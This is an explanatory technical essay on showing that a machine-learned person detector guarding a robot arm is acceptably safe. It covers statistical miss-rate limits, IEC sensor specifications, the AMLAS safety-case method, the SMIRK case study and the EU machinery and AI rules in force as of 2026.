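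Engineers can avoid the assumption by checking, for each recorded entry, whether the detector found the person early enough for the arm to stop. If it did so in all of 300 independent entries drawn at random from use, the upper limit on the rate of missed entries is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, regardless of how misses cluster within an entry. This limit is much higher than 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, but it doesn't rest on an assumption that the researchers' own photographs contradict.

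### From encounters to hours

To compare misses with an hourly limit, the engineers multiply the number of entries per hour by the share of entries in which the detector misses the person for too long. At ten entries an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows one missed entry in a million. A busier cell needs a better detector, because at 100 entries an hour the same limit allows only one missed entry in ten million.

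By the formula used for the 36 images, the team needs about three million independent entries without a miss to show at 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses no more than one entry in a million. Recording them at ten an hour would take 34 years of continuous operation. A company with 100 identical cells could do it in about four months, but only if it didn't change the detector during that time. If the detector missed one person during the test, the team would need about 4.7 million entries.

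The entries must also be independent, so 50 passes by one worker in the same overalls don't count as 50 tests. And someone must notice any misses without relying on the detector.

Sorting the entries into groups doesn't reduce the three million needed. If the detector misses nobody, the most efficient plan is to test each group in proportion to its share of use, which takes as many entries in total as a random sample. In the invented cell, about 30,000 of those entries would have to involve workers in protective suits. Unlisted situations alone could push the miss rate over the limit. In the earlier Good–Turing example, a detector that missed one in ten people in unseen kinds of situation would miss one entry in 20,000, which is 50 times the allowed rate.

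The study of stopped cars shows how much the unit matters. Salay and colleagues arrive at a chance of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. They assume that the car travels at 40 kilometres an hour and has to stop behind another car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. That makes 80 stops an hour, each with a crash probability of up to 10⁻⁴, so the limit allows one crash in about 125 hours. This is a cautious upper limit, not a forecast.

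Engineers must not reduce the hourly figure on the grounds that some of the people the detector misses would step out of the arm's way. They already took this into account when they chose the performance level, so they would be counting it twice.

A second means of detection allows the learned detector a higher miss rate. If motion detection catches 99 per cent of the people the learned detector misses, the learned detector can miss one entry in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 entries without a miss, or roughly four months in a single cell. To support the 99 per cent figure, the team would need about 300 people whom the learned detector missed, all caught by motion detection and representative of the people the learned detector misses in use. Motion detection would not catch a worker lying still.

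Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, similarly judge that a single learned channel on a driverless freight train can't achieve the hazard rates for safety integrity level 3, a grade comparable to performance level e. They propose two independent channels, with two differently trained networks as one option, and a voter that reports an obstacle whenever either channel does. Two networks trained on images without protective suits could easily miss the same suited worker, so the engineers would have to test whether their misses coincide.

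### Limits written for hardware faults

The calculations so far apply an hourly limit meant for hardware faults to a detector that is working as designed. According to Pai, civil aviation engineers set numerical failure targets for hardware but not for software, where they rely on a strict development process to find and correct errors.

Pai argues that such targets can still apply to a learned model. A finished model always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic, but the images it receives in use vary unpredictably. If situations occur with stable frequencies, the share that the model gets wrong is a probability of failure, which engineers can combine with the failure rates of other parts.

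This is a good reason to calculate an hourly rate for misses, since a worker struck by the arm is hurt just as badly when every circuit is working. But it doesn't justify using the rest of the hardware method. Engineers can calculate a relay's failure rate from tests on many identical relays and reduce it by fitting two, whereas two copies of the same detector make the same mistake on the same image. The frequencies can also change suddenly if a company buys new protective suits, but the relay's failure rate would stay the same. Even if the detector meets the hourly limit, engineers should still fix a known weakness in detecting crouching workers.

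The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a specification for sensors that protect people, IEC TS 62998-1, which deals with detection more directly. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026) is the Slovenian publication of a draft that would turn the specification into a full standard. It says the general standards on functional safety give too little guidance on keeping a sensor from missing a specified object under certain environmental conditions. The draft defines "loss of detection capability" as an event in which the sensor doesn't detect something within the manufacturer's limits of use, so a miss can count even if nothing has broken.

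Manufacturers have to specify the kinds of object to detect, their physical properties and the environmental influences under which detection must work. The draft also includes body measurements for children, and notes that sensors in public places may need to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks. The current specification, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), lists separate tables in its contents for loss of detection through environmental interference and for the minimum probability of a correct decision. According to IEC's summary, the specification doesn't cover "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a product's past service. A manufacturer therefore can't meet it by showing a long record without accidents.

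Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, reproduce the rule for decisions:

P > 1 − L/D.

P is the required probability of a correct result, L is the hourly limit on dangerous failures and D is the number of times per hour that the sensor must act. With L = 10⁻⁵ and D = 10, the sensor may fail one time in a million, the same answer as before. The specification also gives fixed minimum values for six performance classes. The last column below applies the 95 per cent rule from the 36-image example.

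| Class | Failures allowed per demand | Demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1,250 |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion |

Morikawa and Matsubara propose using these values for learned components. Their example is a distance sensor whose errors follow a bell curve. An engineer can fit such a curve to a modest number of measurements and calculate how rare a very large error should be. This doesn't work for a person detector's misses, because a worker in an unfamiliar suit is a different kind of case from a worker in overalls. A curve fitted to results for workers in overalls can't reliably predict how often the detector will miss workers in unfamiliar suits. Morikawa and Matsubara themselves list a lack of experience as a difficulty with the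 method.

IEC's approach is still better suited to detectors than the hardware limits alone, because it covers both what the sensor must detect and how often it may fail. Data coverage can help address the first, but the second requires a failure rate.

### What coverage finds

The best argument for coverage is that it reveals systematic weaknesses hidden by an average. If the team in the invented hall records 1,000 ordinary encounters, it can expect about 23 misses, of which about five involve suited workers. The team cannot tell from the overall rate of 2.3 per cent that the detector misses half of the suited workers. If the team instead stages 20 independent entries by suited workers, the detector has only about a one-in-a-million chance (0.5²⁰) of finding them all.

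Staging encounters has a greater advantage over ordinary recording when the situation is rarer. An encounter that occurs once in 10,000 can easily be absent from 10,000 ordinary recordings, but the team may be able to stage it in a few minutes. Staging whole entries also lets the team see whether the detector misses a person briefly or for as long as they stay.

Results for separate groups also remain useful when the hall changes. If the company starts using protective suits more often, the engineers can put the new shares into the weighted sum without repeating every test, whereas a single overall rate from the old hall would be of little use.

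Defenders of coverage can make a more ambitious argument by comparing the detector with ordinary software. Safety engineers accept software without a measured failure rate if its developers followed a strict process and tested it thoroughly. They could treat a learned detector the same way, with data coverage as part of the process. Demanding three million entries would then hold the detector to a stricter standard than the program controlling the arm.

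The comparison fails because the two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. The process for ordinary software is meant to show that the program is correct, and developers fix the errors they find. Developers of a person detector usually know that it will still miss some people after every reasonable improvement, so they have to say how often. If retraining cuts the miss rate for suited workers from 50 to 10 per cent, those workers are much safer, but the overall rate in the invented hall falls only from 2.3 to 1.9 per cent, which is still 19,000 times the allowed rate of one in a million.

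Even the earlier plan for 4,800 staged encounters, ten for each combination of posture, clothing, light and visible fraction, would fall far short of that target. If the encounters were a random sample of use and the detector found everyone, it could still miss as many as one person in about 1,600. Since the team chose the encounters for coverage, it can't claim even that limit for the hall as a whole. It can still use the test to find and correct weaknesses. If it can't collect enough random entries to support the required rate, it has to rely less on the detector, for example by slowing the arm or adding a pressure mat.

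## Writing the argument and assessing it

The manufacturer has to turn its written operating domain, data and miss rates into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An assessor who didn't work on the detector then checks the argument for weak points.

### The six stages of AMLAS

In AMLAS, the University of York's method, developers build the safety case alongside the detector. The claims below paraphrase Paterson and colleagues, and the examples describe an invented robot cell.

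| Stage | Claim the team has to support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector's safety requirements follow from the machine's hazards | The arm must stop before anyone can reach it |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements capture that intent | Find everyone who is at least 40 per cent visible within half a second |
| 3. Data | The team asked for the right data and got them | Ten encounters for each combination of posture, clothing, light and visible fraction |
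| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method suits the requirements | A log of the models the team tried and why it rejected them |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on data its developers never used | Tests with new people |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them in the installed machine | The same tests on the cell's own computer |

Engineers usually draw the claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard for such diagrams. Each claim branches into narrower ones until a document, such as a test report, can support each of them directly. AMLAS supplies template trees with blanks to fill in. Templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. An assessor should be suspicious if every blank contains the name of a document but nobody explains why that document supports the claim.

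In the data stage, a team can show that its data meet its requirements much more easily than it can show that the requirements were right. Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example requires equal numbers of images for every sign. Some wildlife warnings have too few, so the team merges them into one class. The dataset then meets the requirement without any new images. This may be harmless for road signs, but a team that merged "crouching" and "lying" into "low postures" could hide that it has no recordings of anyone lying down.

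Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four dataset properties "from a safety perspective" as one of the open questions, so a team that follows AMLAS still has to find its own reasons for its coverage target.

### From a crossing to a bounding box

Gauerhof and colleagues applied an early version of the method to a self-driving car approaching a British pedestrian crossing. They started with a requirement on the whole car, that it must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and worked down to requirements on the labels.

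1. The car may be travelling at 60 km/h and should brake comfortably, so the detector must find pedestrians at 50 metres.
2. It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position, which the researchers judged a sufficient safety margin.
3. If a label left out a pedestrian's arm, the detector could appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit while breaking it. Every labelled box must therefore contain the whole body.

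An assessor can challenge each step of such a chain. The researchers assume that the car loses about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h would stop in three seconds and cover 25 metres, half the stated distance. The other 25 metres may be a sensible allowance for the car's reaction time, but the researchers don't explain them.

They also required the detector to cope with defined faults in other components. Camera lenses get scratched, so the data had to include images showing the effect. JAAD, the public dataset they checked, had none, and there was no validated model of lens wear for generating them. Nearly all of JAAD's videos also came from one location. The researchers still think such data can help a team explore and refine its requirements. In a robot cell, the equivalent of the scratched lens might be a ceiling camera covered in dust.

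### SMIRK, a published safety case

Borg and colleagues completed all six stages for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, and published its code, data and 34 supporting items. They kept the operating domain deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through open fields, in clear daylight and without other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

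When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone.

The domain allows only one pedestrian, so the data requirements specify that every image of a pedestrian must contain exactly one. Scripts moved each of the simulator's eight figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Such a narrow domain makes full coverage achievable, but the evidence doesn't apply to two people walking together, one of whom may hide the other. The filter's design relies on the same restriction. Once the filter has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, which the researchers justify on the grounds that each scenario contains only one object. Allowing a second pedestrian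 would therefore require reconsidering the filter as well as the data.

The requirements also include different levels of occlusion, but the domain contains nothing that could stand in front of a pedestrian. The researchers therefore tested occlusion only on people at the edge of the image. The detector missed 16 per cent of these people without the filter and 22 per cent with it.

One company led the development, and another led the final tests on the three figures that the developers had not used. The table gives the main results.

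| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m, per image | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row has two limits because the safety case is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99 per cent of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail, but the results table allows 3 per cent. With the filter, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit, although the researchers report that it meets every requirement.

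The detector met the limit on false alarms only with the filter, which also made the system miss far more people. The construction worker, the only man in the final tests, accounted for 92 per cent of the additional misses. He appeared in about 69,000 images, and the detector missed him in 54 of them on its own and in 2,600 with the filter. For the woman in business clothes, misses rose only from 74 to 87. The filter had been trained on three figures in casual and business clothes, so it probably treated the worker as unfamiliar.

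A filter like this can therefore harm the people who are missing from the training data. In SMIRK, the driver can still brake when the filter rejects an image. A robot cell has no driver, so its arm should stop whenever the filter rejects an image.

The researchers also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, selected from 2,430 combinations of conditions. The car braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The scenarios don't cover every pair of values, although the researchers say they do. Six types of pedestrian and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list lacks nine of the 30, including a construction worker walking straight towards the car.

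The performance requirement also has a weak basis. SMIRK must detect 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres, a figure that comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The researchers checked that this figure worked in their simulator, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable accident rate.

Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that SMIRK's learned component is safe within its domain. They add that even this tiny domain needed a large safety case, and that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their work demonstrates the method well, but the evidence that the component is safe is less convincing. Outsiders can find the problems only because the researchers published so much.

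### A proof and its premises

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, tried to make part of such an argument strict enough for a computer to check. They considered a detector that finds pedestrians but sometimes draws the box too small or too far to one side. A car that treats everything outside the box as free road could then hit the pedestrian.

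Their remedy is to enlarge every box. For each training image, a program measures how much the detector's box would have to grow to contain the labelled box. The system then applies the largest factors found, which are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height in their example. They want to prove that an enlarged box always covers the pedestrian within the operating domain. The proof has four premises.

| Premise | Meaning | Support |
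|---|---|---|
| E1 | The training data faithfully approximate the domain, so whatever holds for every training image holds throughout the domain | Assumed |
| E2 | On every training image, the enlarged box covers the labelled box | Measured |
| E3 | On every training image, the labelled box covers the pedestrian | Needs accurate labels |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C | Geometry |

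E2, E3 and E4 together imply that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in every training image. E1 extends this result to the whole domain.

The researchers first tried to use only E1 and E2. When they translated the argument into logic, they found that the conclusion didn't follow without the other two premises. This check is useful because some engineers combine their confidence in separate premises into one figure, and full confidence in E1 and E2 would have given them full confidence in an invalid argument. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat such combined figures as upper bounds at best.

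But the proof can't establish that E1 is true. Everything else in the proof concerns training images or geometry, so only E1 connects it to the people the system will encounter in use. Cheng and colleagues call their version of E1 "extremely strong" and leave a weaker, measurable version to future work.

Taken literally, their formula covers every property that all training images share, including membership in the training set. E1 therefore implies that every image in the domain is already a training image, which is never true of a camera in use.

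A coverage argument needs something like E1 to infer good results in the hall from good results on the data. Full pairwise coverage doesn't establish it, because a new worker can match the training images in every listed attribute and still need a box twice as wide. The detector may also miss such a worker entirely, leaving no box to enlarge.

A team could use evidence to support a more modest premise, which gives a failure rate instead of claiming that the box always covers the person. The machine's designers need a failure rate anyway. Suppose the team sets the width factor using n people drawn at random from actual use, none of whom appear in the training data, and the detector finds all of them. The chance that the next person needs a wider box than any of the n is then at most 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 1,000 for 999 people.

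### Why data and performance can't be judged separately

AMLAS templates use the word "sufficient" for both the data and the test results, and each claim depends on the other. The training data are sufficient if they make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements, so an assessor has to look at the model's performance to judge them. That performance is measured on test data, and a good result means little unless the test data are also sufficient.

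Suppose a manufacturer has ten test recordings of crouching workers and asks two experts to review its safety case. The data expert accepts the ten recordings because the detector found 98 per cent of all the people in the test, and the performance expert accepts that figure because the data expert has approved the dataset. Neither has noticed that ten recordings are too few to show how often the detector misses crouching workers.

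Keeping the verification data separate from the training data solves half of this problem. If the detector does well in a demanding test, it hardly matters whether its training data looked adequate beforehand. But good results can't justify the choice of test data, because an easy test would produce them too. The team needs reasons for that choice that don't depend on the detector, such as a count of who approaches the arm, a checklist of hazards, and the number of encounters needed to rule out a given miss rate.

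The assessor should therefore look at data and performance together for each group. If a detector missed no one in ten encounters with crouching people, the argument should give those figures and state that the true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent, because someone can accept or reject that claim. Listing crouching as "covered" doesn't give the assessor enough information to do either.

### The assessor's questions

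Six questions uncover most of the problems described so far.

| Question | Pass | Fail | Typical warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the attributes? | Safety engineers and people who work on the site, with a reason for each attribute they left out | Developers alone | The list matches the labels that the dataset already had |
| Which combinations are thin? | A count of separate people and encounters for each, with a decision about every gap | One overall percentage | Rare groups merged into larger ones |
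| Are people and sites separate in training and test? | No test person appears in training, nor any test site if the product is for new sites | Frames divided at random | Almost perfect scores from a single room |
| Who labelled the test data? | People who hadn't seen the detector's output, checked against a known head count | Annotators who corrected the detector's own boxes | No estimate of how many people they overlooked |
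| What did the team exclude? | A list made before testing, with results that include the excluded people | Exclusions made after seeing the misses | Totals that differ between tables |
| Does every domain entry lead to data and a result? | Links that work in both directions | A spreadsheet that somebody filled in at the end | Entries without tests, or images that match no entry |

An unsatisfactory answer to one question doesn't always invalidate the case. SMIRK would do well on separation, because its developers never used the three test figures. But it would do badly on the choice of attributes, because Borg and colleagues took their list of pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue rather than from traffic observations or accident statistics. As a result, all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

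The assessor can check the links by picking entries at random. The links from "posture: lying", for example, should lead to a requirement, the recordings of people lying down, the labels and the names of those who made them, and a miss rate. If one entry in ten has a broken link, checking 20 entries gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰).

The assessor should also take some recordings and check whether the domain covers what they show. If one shows a contractor on a ladder and the domain has no entry for ladders, either the domain is incomplete or somebody has broken a limit on use. The manufacturer has to find out which.

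It also helps to ask the team for the recordings of every person the detector missed. If the team can produce them within an hour, it has probably studied them. A team that has only the miss rate can't tell whether the misses have a common cause.

### What to redo after a change

Links between domain entries, data and results are even more useful after a change, because they show which evidence the change affects.

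| Change | What the team has to redo | What it can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| New uniforms | The clothing entry, tests of each new garment in every posture and light level, and each group's share of use | Results for clothes that people still wear |
| New site | The whole domain, the sight lines, the count of who approaches the arm, and tests with local people | The training data and the list of known weaknesses |
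| Retraining | Every test of the detector, including the system's reaction time | The domain, the floor plan and the checked labels |

The safety engineer may never hear about new uniforms, which look like the smallest of these changes. If purchasing orders a different jacket, the old test results no longer apply to the people wearing it. The employer therefore needs a rule that nobody issues new workwear until the engineer has tested the detector on it.

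After retraining, the team needs to test more than the conditions it meant to improve. Two versions of a detector can have the same overall miss rate but miss different people, so the team should compare them person by person. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If the team submits ten inadequate versions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Developers also gradually learn what is in a test that is reused, so the team needs fresh verification data from time to time.

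Even without retraining, the installed model may differ from the one the team tested. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector whose parameters must be stored at lower precision to run on a small computer in the vehicle. They repeat the verification tests on that computer because the compression may reduce performance. They apply the deployment stage to later updates as well as the first installation.

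A change can also invalidate the hazard analysis rather than the data. Clinicians using an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis found a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. According to Paterson and colleagues, this led the developers to re-evaluate the hazard analysis. In a factory, near misses and unexplained stops could reveal similar gaps if someone records them.

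### The rules as of December 2026

In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI devices the regulation covers in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until this summer, the manufacturer of such a system also faced a second set of technical requirements under the EU's AI Act.

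That changed with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which dates from 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety and standards, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a legal instrument for filling in the details of a law.

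According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission's delegated act must carry over the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on data, record-keeping and monitoring after sale.

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months before the AI requirements are due. Its general health and safety requirements cover AI devices throughout that period, as EUROGIP points out. Manufacturers may also use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. If a machine follows such a standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As of August 2026, the Machinery Regulation itself had no harmonised standards on AI.

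In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the delay. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. With no record, nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They are right that an optional standard is weaker than a legal duty, though the general requirements still apply to the forklift. A manufacturer can close part of the gap by keeping such records now, since it needs them to investigate missed detections anyway.

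The timetable does not appear to have changed since. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still lists the AI Act as taking full effect in 2028.

ISO and the IEC are also working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification for functional safety and AI systems. Because it is still a draft, its contents may change, and following it doesn't give a manufacturer any presumption of conformity.

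Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act sets a coverage threshold. The AI Act's rule on data, which the delegated act has to carry over, requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" and as complete as possible for the intended purpose, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". A figure in a draft specification would not bind anyone. An assessor therefore has to judge the manufacturer's reasons for choosing a coverage figure.
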